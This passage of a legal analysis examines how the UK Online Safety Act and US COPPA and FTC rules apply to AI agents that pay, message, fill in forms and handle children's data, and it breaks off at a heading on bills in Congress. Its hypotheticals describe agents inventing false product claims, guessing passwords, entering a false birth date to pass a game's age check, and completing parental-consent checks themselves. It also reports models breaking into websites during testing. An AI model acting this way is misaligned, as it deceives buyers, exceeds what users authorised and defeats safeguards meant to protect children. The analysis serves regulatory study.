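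Suppose Anna asks an agent to find her a new bicycle. It opens a marketplace, follows a link to a seller's profile and copies a fraudulent offer into its answer. If Anna had followed that link herself, the profile would probably fall outside the search duties. But she has interacted only with the agent, which presented the offer in response to her request, so the offer is arguably a search result. On this reading, the provider would have to assess how often its agent recommends fraudulent sellers, but not the risk that the agent pays one of them.

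An assistant that lets users share its output with one another becomes a user-to-user service. If it also includes a public search engine, it is a "combined service" under the Act, and its provider must carry out both the user-to-user and search risk assessments. Section 8(2) excludes the search engine from the user-to-user assessment under section 9, but that exclusion doesn't cover payments, emails and file changes, because they aren't part of the search engine.

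The wording of section 9 suggests that it covers the whole service, though the provider could object that it covers only the part where users share content. Section 9 refers to "the service", whereas section 64, on identity checks, is expressly limited to "the user-to-user part". The provider's better argument is that section 6 describes these duties as relating to content and activity "on their services", while a payment to a shop takes place somewhere else. But a fraudster who directs the agent from the provider's app is using the provider's service, even if the payment is made elsewhere.

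A company whose agent has a share button could therefore have to assess whether criminals use the agent's payment function, even though the button has nothing to do with payments. That is an odd result, and Ofcom may prefer a narrower reading.

### Could an agent's command count as content?

Treating an agent's actions as content would be another way to bring them into the assessment. Section 236 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines content as anything communicated by means of an internet service, publicly or privately, including "data of any description". An order, a payment instruction and a guessed password are data that an agent sends over the internet, so they probably fit the definition.

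Other definitions remove most of the effect. To "encounter" content is to read, view, hear or otherwise experience it, so nobody encounters a password that goes straight to a login server. Content is user-generated only if another user of the same service may encounter it. Under section 59(14), only user-generated content of the regulated kinds can be illegal content on a user-to-user service.

Suppose Anna's agent guesses the password to a buyer's email account. The password is content under section 236's broad definition, but no other user of the agent will see it, so it can't be illegal content on the agent's service. If the agent is a search service, the password isn't search content either, because the agent sent it to another company rather than presenting it to Anna.

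Section 59(3) is also hard to apply to an agent's actions. It sets out when content "consisting of certain words, images, speech or sounds" amounts to an offence. A guessed password might count as words, but a click on a "delete" button is hard to describe as any of these.

The broad definition includes private messages and listings, but a narrower one would have included them too, because people read them. The question in section 9 about priority offences is a much better basis for covering actions that nobody reads, though it applies only if the action helps someone commit one of the listed crimes.

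### Which harms match a priority offence?

The *Online Safety Act 2023* lists priority offences for terrorism in Schedule 5, for child sexual exploitation and abuse in Schedule 6, and the rest in Schedule 7. There are more than 130 in all, according to Computer Weekly's *Self-harm and cyberflashing added to online safety offences list*. The table compares the five kinds of agent harm with Schedule 7.

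| Agent harm | Closest priority offences | Example with no matching offence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Threats to kill, harassment | One review that falsely calls a buyer a thief |
| Transaction | Fraud, money laundering, illegal sales of drugs or weapons | An honest sale at a tenth of the bicycle's value |
| Intrusion | None for the break-in itself | Entering a manufacturer's server to copy a price list |
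| Disclosure | Stalking, coercive control | Sending Anna's address to the wrong buyer by mistake |
| Coordination | Conspiracy to commit a listed offence, foreign interference | Sellers' agents settling on the same high price |

Fraud is the entry in Schedule 7 most relevant to agents. The schedule lists fraud by false representation, fraud by abuse of position, taking part in a fraudulent business, and making or supplying articles for use in fraud. Under the Fraud Act 2006, articles include computer programs, so a platform where users publish their own agents should consider whether some of those agents are tools for scams.

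Computer misuse is missing from Schedule 7. As enacted in 2023, the schedule contained no offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the main UK law against hacking. Ministers have since used *The Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), reproduced by BAILII, to add the sharing of intimate images without consent. Computer Weekly reports that the government added self-harm and cyberflashing offences in December 2025. None of these additions concerns breaking into computers.

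An intrusion can still be relevant if it helps someone commit a priority offence. If a fraudster's agent enters a buyer's email account to change the payment details on an invoice, the break-in facilitates fraud. If an agent enters the same account because the buyer has stopped replying, there may be no priority offence, although the buyer loses privacy in both cases.

Non-priority offences against individuals can also make content illegal. But section 59(6) excludes several that are common in online selling, including offences about intellectual property and the safety or quality of goods. As enacted, it also excludes offences under the 2008 regulations on unfair trading. Counterfeit helmets are therefore a clearer case in the EU, where Recital 12 of the DSA mentions counterfeit goods. In the UK, the marketplace would usually have to connect them with fraud, such as a seller dishonestly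 claiming they are genuine.

The false review may be illegal content in the EU under national defamation law. In the UK, illegal content must amount to a criminal offence and defamation is a civil matter, so one false review is unlikely to count unless it forms part of something like harassment.

Disclosure is harder to match with an offence. If Anna's former partner tricks the marketplace's assistant into revealing where she lives, he is using the service to facilitate stalking. It is less clear that anyone has used the service for that purpose if the assistant sends him the address by mistake. The marketplace should find the weakness in either case, because it must identify functionalities that could facilitate stalking. Section 233 counts direct messages and location sharing as functionalities.

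The Act also defines harm as "physical or psychological harm", which leaves out financial loss. The assessment still covers fraud, because the duty to reduce the risk of priority offences is separate from the duty to reduce the risk of harm. But when the marketplace rates how severe the harm from a fraud could be, it is supposed to consider the victim's distress, not the amount stolen. It has to consider only harm to individuals, so a bicycle shop's losses don't count.

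### Whose intentions count when a bot writes the post?

Many offences depend on what a person knew or intended. Fraud by false representation requires dishonesty, an intention to make a gain or cause a loss, and knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue or misleading. If an agent describes an aluminium bicycle frame as carbon fibre, the listing is false, but it is fraud only if someone had the required state of mind.

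Section 192 requires providers to judge whether content is illegal using all the relevant information reasonably available to them. If this gives them reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, they must treat the content as illegal, unless they also have reasonable grounds to infer a successful defence. They don't need the level of proof that a criminal court requires.

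For content from a bot, section 192(7) applies the test to "a person who may be assumed to control the bot". If the provider knows who actually controls it, that person's conduct and state of mind may count instead. This partly answers Taylor Wessing's question about whose intent matters when a machine produces the content.

The rule works well for a scammer who runs a thousand fake accounts. The marketplace may not know who set them up, but it can reasonably assume that person meant to deceive buyers. The software is only a tool, like a program that sends bulk email.

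Anna's case is harder. She asked her agent to sell a bicycle for a good price, and it invented the carbon-fibre frame without telling her. When the marketplace sees the false listing, it may assume the seller intended to deceive. If Anna then proves that she gave an honest instruction, the marketplace has to consider her actual state of mind and no longer has grounds to infer fraud. The listing may then no longer be illegal content, even though it would deceive a buyer just as badly.

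The AI company isn't an obvious alternative defendant. It may have tested the agent carelessly, but that isn't the same as dishonesty, and it probably never knew about the bicycle. Anna's position would change if she noticed that her agent, which the company designed, exaggerates and she left it running. She would then know that its claims might be untrue, though a prosecutor would still have to show that she was dishonest.

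The word "control" fits poorly when an agent chooses its own steps. Anna controls the agent's goal and the AI company controls its design, but neither approved the sentence about the frame. The more freedom the agent has, the less a person's state of mind explains what it wrote.

Offences that don't depend on dishonesty are easier for a marketplace to assess, because it doesn't have to decide whether anyone intended to deceive the buyer. For example, selling a knife to someone under 18 is a priority offence, and an agent that lists knives without checking buyers' ages creates an obvious risk of it.

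The Act also leaves a gap when an agent acts without producing content that anyone reads. Section 192 covers judgements about whether content is of a particular kind, but there is no equivalent for deciding whether someone has used a service to commit an offence. If an agent following an innocent instruction opens false accounts and moves money between them, the Act doesn't specify whose intentions the provider should consider.

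This uncertainty matters less in a risk assessment than in a decision about one listing, because a marketplace can record that agents often invent product features and that some users will exploit this without proving what any particular seller intended. But a company could conclude that none of its agent's own inventions can be fraud because no person intended them. It would then have a respectable legal argument for leaving a large risk out of its assessment.

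### What the children's assessment adds

A service that children are likely to use needs a separate children's risk assessment. The Act counts anyone under 18 as a child. Section 11 applies to user-to-user services and section 28 to search services, and both concern three categories of content:

- Primary priority content consists of pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders.
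- Priority content includes bullying, abuse or hatred aimed at people with certain characteristics, serious violence, dangerous stunts and encouragement to take harmful substances.
- Non-designated content is any other kind that creates a real risk of serious harm to a noticeable number of UK children.

The provider must consider different age groups separately. Under section 11, it must also examine how the service's design affects the risk of harm, especially functionalities that let adults search for or contact other users, including children. The assessment must also cover features that make children use the service more, such as autoplaying videos.

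Suppose Anna's 12-year-old son, Leo, uses an AI agent while playing an online game. The agent spends £300 on items for his character, then messages an adult player to arrange a trade and mentions where Leo goes to school. It hasn't shown Leo anything violent or sexual.

The spending is easier to classify because the Act largely leaves it out. Harm must be physical or psychological, and section 60(3) keeps risks arising from content's "potential financial impact" out of the non-designated category. The provider might have to consider any serious distress Leo felt about the money, but it wouldn't have to treat the lost £300 as harm.

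For the conversation with the adult, however, the section 11 assessment should consider the messaging feature even if the messages are friendly, provided the agent is part of the game and both players are users of it. Section 11(6)(e) refers to the effect of functionalities on harm "that might be suffered by children", without limiting this to harm from the listed kinds of content. Section 13(4) limits some safety duties to harm from the nature of the content, but not the general duty in section 12(2) to reduce the risks found in the assessment.

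A provider could reply that the whole assessment concerns the three categories of content, and that design matters only because it exposes children to such content. That reading is possible, but it makes the specific reference to contact from adults hard to explain, because an adult can spend weeks gaining a child's trust before sending any content in those categories.

The protection is much weaker if Leo uses a standalone assistant to email the adult. The Act defines a user-to-user service's functionalities mainly as features that let users of that service interact with one another, and the adult isn't a user of the assistant. If the assistant is a search service, section 28 covers content harmful to children only if it is search content, and section 25 excludes features outside the search engine from the duty. The company could therefore assess risks to children thoroughly without considering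 whom its agent contacts.

If an agent on a marketplace sells a knife to Leo, a child, the sale belongs in the illegal-content assessment as a possible priority offence. A lawful purchase that a parent would object to, such as an expensive subscription, usually belongs in neither that assessment nor the children's risk assessment.

### Ofcom's evidence on children

Many UK children already use AI chatbots, the kind of product from which consumer agents are developing. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports Ofcom's finding that 81% of children aged 11 to 17 had used one in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Of the children who use chatbots, 35% do so daily, and more than half use them for homework or hobbies. About 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had turned to one for company or someone to talk to.

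Companionship was also a theme of Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November. Ofcom released a discussion paper on AI companions the same day, as part of *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). An assistant that a child treats as a friend may have more influence over the child when it suggests buying something or contacting someone, though the figures don't test this.

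An earlier study, Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026), used several sources, including a tracking survey and passive measurement of children's online activity, to compare children's experiences before and after the Act's child-safety duties took effect in July 2025. Nearly three-quarters of children aged 11 to 17 had encountered harmful content, according to MLex's *UK children increasingly rely on personalized feeds and AI, Ofcom research finds* (2026). Children also showed limited understanding of how personalised feeds and AI work, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on asking a child to confirm an agent's actions.

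PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* adds that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI tools and 72% played games online. The 56% isn't directly comparable with the 81% in November, because it includes younger children and the category of technology was worded differently. The gaming figure matters because games combine messages from strangers with things to buy, and an agent could handle both.

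The duties have not yet clearly reduced children's exposure to harmful content. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) reports that the overall share of children who encountered such content did not change significantly in the first nine months. That is a short time in which to judge such a large scheme, but the result gives no reason to assume that written assessments quickly make children safer.

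These figures show how many children could be affected if ordinary chatbots gained the ability to spend money, delete files or write to strangers. They do not count children whose agents have already done these things, so they do not show how often the harm occurs.

The Act helps explain why the evidence is so focused on content. Section 63 requires Ofcom to report at least every three years on how common harmful content is and how severely it affects children. Ofcom published the first of these reports, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), in October. In its *Call for evidence* (2026), issued in February, Ofcom had sought information on children's exposure to such content and the physical or psychological harm that results.

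Ofcom must use the report to advise on whether the lists of harmful content need changing, which is useful when a new kind of dangerous video appears. But a harmful purchase by an agent wouldn't fit on either list, so the review isn't designed to find that problem, even if it were growing. Ofcom can study such problems in other research, as it has with AI companions.

### When a new ability needs a new assessment

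Providers must assess risks again before a significant change, under sections 9 and 26 for illegal content and sections 11 and 28 for children. The new assessment must cover the effects of the proposed change, so providers don't necessarily have to repeat the whole assessment.

The UK threshold is lower than the DSA's "critical impact" test. A provider must assess a significant change even if it doesn't expect a serious risk. However, the Online Safety Act doesn't define "significant".

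Letting the marketplace's assistant take payments, when it could previously only write listings, is a significant change on any ordinary reading. Before offering the new ability, the marketplace must assess whether it makes fraud or money laundering easier. Letting the assistant message buyers without asking Anna first should also count as a significant change, because it removes a human check.

The result can be different for a search service because section 25 limits its duties to search. If a provider adds payments to a standalone assistant without changing its search engine, it could argue that it has nothing new to assess. Replacing the underlying model is a stronger reason for a new assessment because the assistant may then choose and summarise web pages differently. The law could therefore require more attention to a change in the assistant's answers than to its new power to spend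 money.

A provider must also keep its assessments up to date when its own product hasn't changed, including when Ofcom makes a significant change to the relevant risk profile, which is Ofcom's description of the risks for a type of service. Computer Weekly notes that providers had to update their assessments after self-harm and cyberflashing became priority offences. Ofcom could prompt thousands of services to consider agents by adding them to its risk profiles, even if those services had launched nothing new.

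The public may not see the results of these assessments. Section 23 requires user-to-user providers to keep a written record of every assessment, but only those in Category 1 of Ofcom's register must summarise the findings in their terms of service and send Ofcom the full record. Users of a smaller marketplace would have no easy way to tell whether it had assessed its selling assistant carefully or barely mentioned it.

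### A law about systems, or about content?

The Act's text offers good support for reading it as a law about systems. Section 1 aims to make services "safe by design", and section 10 requires measures across all areas of a user-to-user service, including its functionalities, algorithms and rules on access. A provider can't meet these duties merely by deleting illegal posts. For an agent, suitable measures could include a spending limit, a delay before a large payment or a ban on messaging strangers in bulk.

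Graham Smith, who writes a blog on internet law, is much more sceptical. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), he argues that the Act has "defectively designed foundations" and questions whether a series of amendments can repair them. He also complains that people tend to picture large social media companies when they discuss the Act, although it covers marketplaces, games, file-sharing services and volunteer-run forums too.

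This objection matters in practice because many of the providers covered are small. Smith cites a government estimate that the law would cover 100,000 providers worldwide. Of the 25,000 in the UK, about 80% were expected to be businesses with fewer than ten employees. A bicycle club with a discussion forum may have to consider the risks from automated accounts, even if nobody in the club knows how AI agents work. A provider's size and capacity affect which safety measures are proportionate under the Act, but the club still has to do the assessment.

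Smith also stresses that providers should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what the law requires. He does not discuss the plans for AI services, but this principle is a strong argument against stretching the present definitions to cover every agent action. Few companies would predict that "content harmful to children" includes a payment or that a deleted file counts as illegal content.

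The same principle is a weaker argument against applying section 9 to an assistant that takes payments on a marketplace. Fraud is a priority offence, the Act's wording covers using the service to commit it, and a company that gives software access to money can foresee that criminals will try to exploit it. The assessment can therefore include this risk on an ordinary reading of the Act.

The systems view is more convincing as an account of how providers should reduce a listed risk than as a reason to add risks that the Act leaves out. A confirmation step might be a proportionate measure against fraud, and it could also stop Anna's agent from accepting 40 euros for a 400-euro bicycle. But the Act doesn't require the marketplace to design the step to prevent that mistake, and the marketplace could lawfully choose another fraud control that wouldn't help her.

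The gap in covering computer misuse would be comparatively easy to narrow, because ministers can add offences to Schedule 7 by regulations under section 222. A named offence would be clearer for providers than a broad reading of "content". If ministers added one, user-to-user services would have to consider the risk of people using agents to break into accounts. A standalone assistant that counts only as a search service would be largely unaffected, because section 26 would still not require its provider to assess how people might use it to commit a crime.

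## Does COPPA reach what an agent does with a child's data?

COPPA applies to AI agents more readily than the EU and UK laws do, but it covers much less of their behavior. The duty to obtain a parent's consent can apply to any commercial online service, so an agent doesn't have to be part of a search engine or a platform. But COPPA regulates only data. Once a parent has agreed to the collection of a child's name, the agent could waste $300 of the family's money without its provider breaking the COPPA Rule.

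### Operators, collection and actual knowledge

Section 312.2 of the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (eCFR) defines an operator as anyone who runs a website or online service for commercial purposes and collects or maintains personal information about its users. A company is also an operator if a service provider collects the information on its behalf, or if it benefits from letting another company collect information directly from its users. A game studio therefore can't avoid COPPA by renting its in-game assistant from an AI company.

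Collection means "the gathering of any personal information from a child by any means". It includes prompting a child to submit information, letting a child make it public, and passively tracking a child. Personal information includes names, home addresses, phone numbers, recordings of a child's voice and identifiers such as an IP address. The 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and facial templates, as the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson notes in *Overview of FTC's 2026 Children's Privacy Focus*.

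Almost any online assistant collects some personal information from a child who uses it, so the exceptions to parental consent matter. An operator doesn't need consent to use an IP address solely to run its service. It also doesn't need consent for a recording of a child's voice if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request, collects nothing else and deletes the recording immediately. This exception covers a seven-year-old asking a voice assistant for a song, but it no longer applies if she dictates her address so that the assistant can put it in a form.

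The information must also come from a child. If Anna tells her agent where her daughter lives and the agent gives the address to a stranger, COPPA doesn't apply because an adult supplied the address, even though the daughter is in as much danger as if she had typed it herself.

The Rule uses the term "actual knowledge" without defining it. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting the Adoption of Age-Verification Technology* (February 2026) gives one example, in which an operator has actual knowledge because an age check identifies a user as 11. It says operators can gain such knowledge in other ways but doesn't list them.

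COPPA applies to a service "directed to children" whether or not the operator knows any individual user's age. The FTC decides who a service is directed to from evidence such as its subject matter, animated characters, advertising, user reviews and the ages of people who use similar services. A service whose primary audience is children must treat every user as a child. A service also counts as directed to children if its operator knows it is collecting information directly from users of another operator's service for children. An AI company that knows its assistant is running inside a game for eight-year-olds could therefore have duties under COPPA even if it never learns any player's age.

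### The 2025 amendments

Three of the changes that became enforceable on 22 April 2026 matter most for agents. The first is that parents must be able to agree to a company's own use of their child's information without also agreeing to its disclosure to third parties. The company needs separate consent for that disclosure unless it is "integral" to the service. When the FTC adopted the amendments, it said that disclosing children's information to train AI systems isn't integral.

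The second change bars companies from keeping a child's information indefinitely and requires them to publish a written policy stating why they keep it, the business need for keeping it and a deadline for deleting it. This is awkward for an assistant that works better the more it remembers, because personalising future tasks has no obvious end date and the provider would have to choose one.

The third change requires a written security programme, which includes the yearly assessment of risks to children's data. The operator must also put at least one employee in charge of the programme, introduce safeguards against the risks and test whether they work. The Rule requires no other risk assessment. FTC-approved industry self-regulation schemes, known as safe harbor programs, must also review their members every year, but they check for compliance with privacy rules, not for new dangers.

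Data security safeguards for an agent must take account of possible unauthorised disclosure, misuse, alteration or destruction of a child's data. The assessment should therefore cover risks to confidentiality, such as a stranger tricking the agent into revealing a child's address, and risks to integrity, such as the agent deleting a child's stored profile while tidying up.

The COPPA risk assessment doesn't have to cover an assistant that buys the wrong thing, or one that introduces a child to an adult stranger without passing on any of the child's data. In the UK, by contrast, providers of user-to-user services must consider features that let adults contact children when carrying out a children's risk assessment.

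### A ten-year-old's assistant signs up to a game

Suppose Anna's ten-year-old daughter, Mia, asks a general-purpose assistant to sign her up for an online game. She gives it her name, email address and home address. The assistant opens the game's website and fills in the form, entering a date of birth and including her home address because the form has a box for it.

The assistant's provider collects information when Mia types her details, and the game's operator collects it when the form arrives. The operator would have only a weak argument that it received the form from software and not "from a child", because the definition covers gathering "by any means" and Mia would plainly be the source if her browser had filled in the form automatically. An agent that chooses what to write is further removed from her than a browser is, but she still supplied her own address.

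It is harder to say who knows that Mia is ten. If she mentions her age in the conversation, the provider has the sentence on its servers, but perhaps no employee has read it. The provider could argue that a sentence in a log is not knowledge, and that Congress chose a stricter standard than "should have known". That argument is much weaker if the assistant then uses the information, for example by choosing simpler words or saving "user is ten" in its memory. A company that has built a system to act on a child's age can't easily claim not to have the information. Neither the Rule nor the FTC's statement deals with this situation.

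The game's operator knows only what the form contains. If the assistant enters Mia's real date of birth, the operator has actual knowledge that she is a child and must obtain Anna's consent. If the game doesn't accept children, the assistant might enter 1990 as her birth year to complete the task. The operator of a general-audience game would then have no reason to think Mia was a child.

The same false date would also defeat the protection on a "mixed audience" service, which appeals to children but doesn't target them as its primary audience. Such a service may ask visitors their age and treat only those it identifies as under 13 as children. It must ask neutrally and not encourage lying, but this rule doesn't cover another company's agent that lies without encouragement. Mia would get the full protections regardless of what the form contained only if the game were aimed primarily at children.

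The provider may therefore know Mia's age and the game's operator may not, even though the operator ends up with her address.

If COPPA applies to the provider, sending the address to the game is a disclosure, which the Rule defines as releasing a child's information to a third party "for any purpose". The provider would probably argue that the disclosure is integral to its service, because an agent that can't fill in forms on other websites isn't much use. That argument is persuasive for the email address, which the game needs to create an account, but less so for the home address, which a game normally doesn't need.

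COPPA's parental notice requirement also fits agents badly. The notice must name the third parties that will receive the information, or give specific categories of them. A company that shares data with three advertising partners can easily list them, but the provider of an agent that may visit any website can't list the recipients in advance. The provider could give a category such as "websites your child asks to use", but that isn't very specific.

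Before releasing a child's information to third parties, an operator must also take reasonable steps to determine that they can keep it secure, and must obtain written assurances from them. An agent that finds a game and signs up within a minute will not have obtained those assurances. The provider might reply that this requirement, in section 312.8(c), covers only companies that handle data on its behalf. The wording leaves some room for that reading, but it mentions "releasing" information separately from collecting or maintaining it for the operator, which may support a broader reading. Under the broader reading, an agent could give a child's details only to websites that its provider had already checked. That would protect children well but make agents much less convenient.

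The Rule also prohibits the game from requiring Mia to disclose more than is reasonably necessary to play. An optional address box doesn't break this prohibition. But an agent with the address in its memory may fill in every box it can, including one that a ten-year-old in a hurry might leave empty.

Anna can ask either company what it holds about Mia and tell it to delete the information. But deleting the provider's copy doesn't delete the game company's, and Anna won't contact the game company if she doesn't know that Mia has an account. An activity log that parents could read would solve this problem, but the Rule doesn't specifically require one.

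If Mia instead uses free software on the family laptop, there may be no provider with duties. Volunteers who publish code without running a commercial service aren't operators, and nobody collects information that stays on the laptop. If the software sends Mia's messages to a company's remote model, that company may be an operator, and the same questions about what it knows apply. The game has the same duties in either case.

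### Could an agent give a parent's consent?

Consent under COPPA must come from a parent or legal guardian. The Rule requires a method "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology," to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent. Most of the acceptable methods it lists rely on something a parent has or knows and a young child doesn't. An agent that can use Anna's accounts may have access to the same things.

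| Method in the Rule | What an agent with access to Anna's accounts could do |
|---|---|
| Card payment that notifies the account holder | Pay with her saved card and perhaps archive the notification |
| Multiple-choice questions about the parent | Find the answers in her files |
| Email or text message, followed by a further confirmation | Reply to both messages |
| Call to trained staff | Possibly make the call with a synthetic voice |
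| Photo identification compared with a new picture of the parent's face | Supply the identification, but not easily the new picture |

The problem is clearest with the multiple-choice questions, which the Rule requires to be too difficult for a child of 12 or younger in the household to answer. A ten-year-old probably doesn't know which bank gave her mother a loan in 2014, but an assistant that has read her mother's email might be able to answer.

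Only operators that don't disclose children's information can use the email and text methods. The provider of an assistant that passes Mia's details to other websites couldn't use either method. The game's operator could, provided it didn't share her information or make it public.

Whether the agent's answer counts as consent should depend on what the parent decided. If Anna reads the notice, decides to agree and tells her agent to complete the form, the agent is only submitting her decision. If she once told it to "deal with anything from Mia's school or games", she has much less clearly authorised this particular use of Mia's data. The Rule requires a parent to receive notice of the practices and authorise them, and a parent who never saw the notice has not received notice or given authorisation in any ordinary sense.

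If Mia uses her mother Anna's agent to approve her own account, there is no parental consent. But the game's operator may still have complied with the Rule, which requires only reasonable efforts to obtain consent. The operator chose a listed method and received the right answers. As agents become common, the Rule's reference to "available technology" could become a reason to abandon methods that software can complete. Until then, Anna could lose her say over Mia's data even if the operator complies.

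### What the enforcement cases have been about

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is the closest thing to an agent in an earlier COPPA case. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over allegations that it had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' requests to delete data. The case is a useful precedent for assistants that keep users' data for a long time. However, it concerned what Amazon stored after children spoke to Alexa, and would have been much the same if Alexa could perform only the simplest tasks.

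In September 2025, the FTC announced two settlements, including one with Apitor, which makes toy robots. According to the FTC's case summaries, the Apitor settlement resolved allegations that the company's app enabled a third party in China to collect children's location data without parental consent. It included a $500,000 penalty, which was suspended because Apitor couldn't pay, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Apitor must also delete data collected in breach of the COPPA Rule and report on its compliance after a year (Alston & Bird, 2025). The FTC held Apitor responsible for what another company's software did inside its app, and a game studio that uses another company's agent is in a similar position.

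Disney allegedly failed to label some of its YouTube videos as "Made for Kids", which allowed YouTube to collect data from children who watched them and use it for targeted advertising, according to the National Law Review. Disney agreed to pay $10 million, and a judge approved the order in December 2025. Disney must also review how it labels its videos, though Corporate Compliance Insights reports that this duty can lapse if YouTube becomes able to determine the age range of all its users.

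A third case from 2025, a lawsuit against the anonymous messaging app Sendit, deals a little more directly with harmful actions. The FTC alleges that Sendit collected children's data unlawfully, sent users messages from fake "people" and tricked them into paying to learn who had written to them. An AI agent could do all of this, but the FTC claims that the company deceived its users, not that its software did something unplanned.

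The main COPPA case of 2026 is against TikTok. The government sued in 2024, alleging that children aged 12 and under could bypass a "Kids Mode" that would have restricted data collection, according to MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026). On 21 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement in which TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million if the court cancelled a 2019 consent decree (a court-enforced settlement) against its predecessor, Musical.ly. The department emphasised that TikTok had not been found liable.

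On 21 September the judge refused to end the 2019 decree solely at the department's request, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) describes a rejection of the whole $400 million settlement, but two days earlier Shepardson's *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (2026) had reported that the judge would reject only part of it.

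None of these cases depended on an autonomous action by an AI system. Loeb & Loeb describe the FTC's recent enforcement on children's privacy as "somewhat routine". It may stay routine even as agents spread, because a company breaks the COPPA Rule as soon as it collects a child's information without the required consent. The FTC doesn't have to prove what an agent later did with that information, so the first COPPA case against an agent provider could easily be about a failure to get consent.

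### The chatbot orders and the age-check statement

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after launch, enforce age limits, and use or share what people tell the chatbots.

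Some of these questions resemble the contents of a UK children's risk assessment, so the FTC can find out what companies know about risks to children, but only from the companies it chooses and after their products are in use. The inquiry also focused on relationships and conversation. An assistant that signs children up to games or spends their parents' money raises different questions, although a child may use the same product for conversation and for these tasks.

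The FTC's February 2026 statement on age checks addresses a problem that COPPA creates. A company may need to collect a child's personal information, such as a picture of her face, to find out that she is a child, but it would normally need a parent's consent first. The FTC now says it will not enforce the Rule against general-audience and mixed-audience services for collecting information solely to determine a user's age. To qualify, companies must use the information for nothing else, delete it promptly, keep it secure, explain the practice in their privacy policies and choose methods likely to be reasonably accurate. They may share it only with third parties that give written assurances about protecting and deleting it.

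This makes age checks safer for companies but doesn't require them. If the provider of Mia's assistant checks her age, it learns that she is ten and needs Anna's consent for everything else it collects. A competitor that never checks can more easily claim it didn't know a user was a child. The actual-knowledge standard therefore gives companies a reason not to check, and Womble Bond Dickinson notes that politicians from both parties have tried to narrow or remove it.

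Agents complicate age verification because both the assistant and the game could check Mia's age. At an FTC workshop in January, panellists asked which company in the supply chain is responsible for verification, according to Greenberg Traurig. It would make sense for the assistant's provider to check once and pass the result to each website, so the agent couldn't invent a birthday. The FTC's statement seems to allow this if the websites give the required assurances, but it doesn't mention agents. The FTC plans to review how the Rule treats age checks and could settle the question then.

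### Unfair and deceptive practices

The FTC can also act under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which may suit agents' actions better than COPPA because it prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not they involve personal data or children. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

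Suppose Mia's assistant spends $300 of Anna's money on items for the game. COPPA doesn't cover the loss, but the unfairness test fits it well. Anna has lost money, and she couldn't reasonably have prevented it if the assistant never asked her and its settings gave no warning. A confirmation step would cost the company little, so the company would struggle to argue that the benefits of leaving it out outweigh the injury. Small losses to thousands of families can count as "substantial" injury, even if one mistaken purchase might not.

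The FTC used this reasoning in 2014, when it accused Apple and Amazon of unfairly charging parents for in-app purchases that children had made without permission. Apple settled, and a federal court ruled against Amazon in 2016. The harm in those cases was the charge itself, so the FTC didn't need to find illegal content or misused data. An agent provider could argue that those cases involved a predictable flaw in a payment system, while its own agent made an unpredictable mistake, but that defence would weaken once parents started to complain.

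The FTC used both powers in a more recent case. Cognosphere, a games company, agreed in January 2025 to pay $20 million over allegations that it had violated COPPA and deceived players about the real cost of in-game purchases. The settlement also required it to block purchases by children under 16 unless a parent consents. A similar order against an agent provider could require parental approval for payments and protect teenagers COPPA doesn't cover.

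Deception is the simpler theory if a company has made a promise. A provider that advertises that its assistant always asks before spending money has misled parents if the assistant doesn't ask. Loeb & Loeb report that the FTC intends to ask whether a service's design harms children, what causes the harm and whether the agency can address that cause. Whether it can will depend particularly on whether the company made false statements about its privacy practices or wasn't open about them. A careful company could reduce its legal risk by promising less, which would leave the FTC to rely on unfairness.

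The scope of the deception theory is already in dispute. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat AI developers as probably deceiving consumers if they steer a model's answers towards goals that users don't expect without disclosing it. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and that the US constitution protects such choices as editorial judgement. The editorial-judgement objection is less convincing for an agent's purchases than for a chatbot's answers, because charging Anna's card isn't an expression of opinion.

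The FTC has begun to examine what agents do. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents, after models had broken into websites during testing. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and also covers safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. This account relies largely on one unnamed source, who said the investigation focuses on possible consumer protection violations. The demands gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, so they don't establish that either company broke the law.

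The FTC may have difficulty showing a connection with consumers. If an unreleased model breaks into a company's server during a test, that company isn't a customer who relied on a promise. The FTC could point to customers who believed the developer's safety claims, or to people whose data the model reached. States can make similar arguments under their own laws. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on the same day, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing.

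Section 5 has two disadvantages compared with COPPA. It doesn't require a company to assess its agent before launch, so the FTC usually acts only after people have complained. The FTC also generally can't seek civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5 alone, but it can for a first breach of the COPPA Rule. A provider concerned only about fines would therefore worry more about failing to get parental consent than about an agent that wastes parents' money.

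### The bills in Congress

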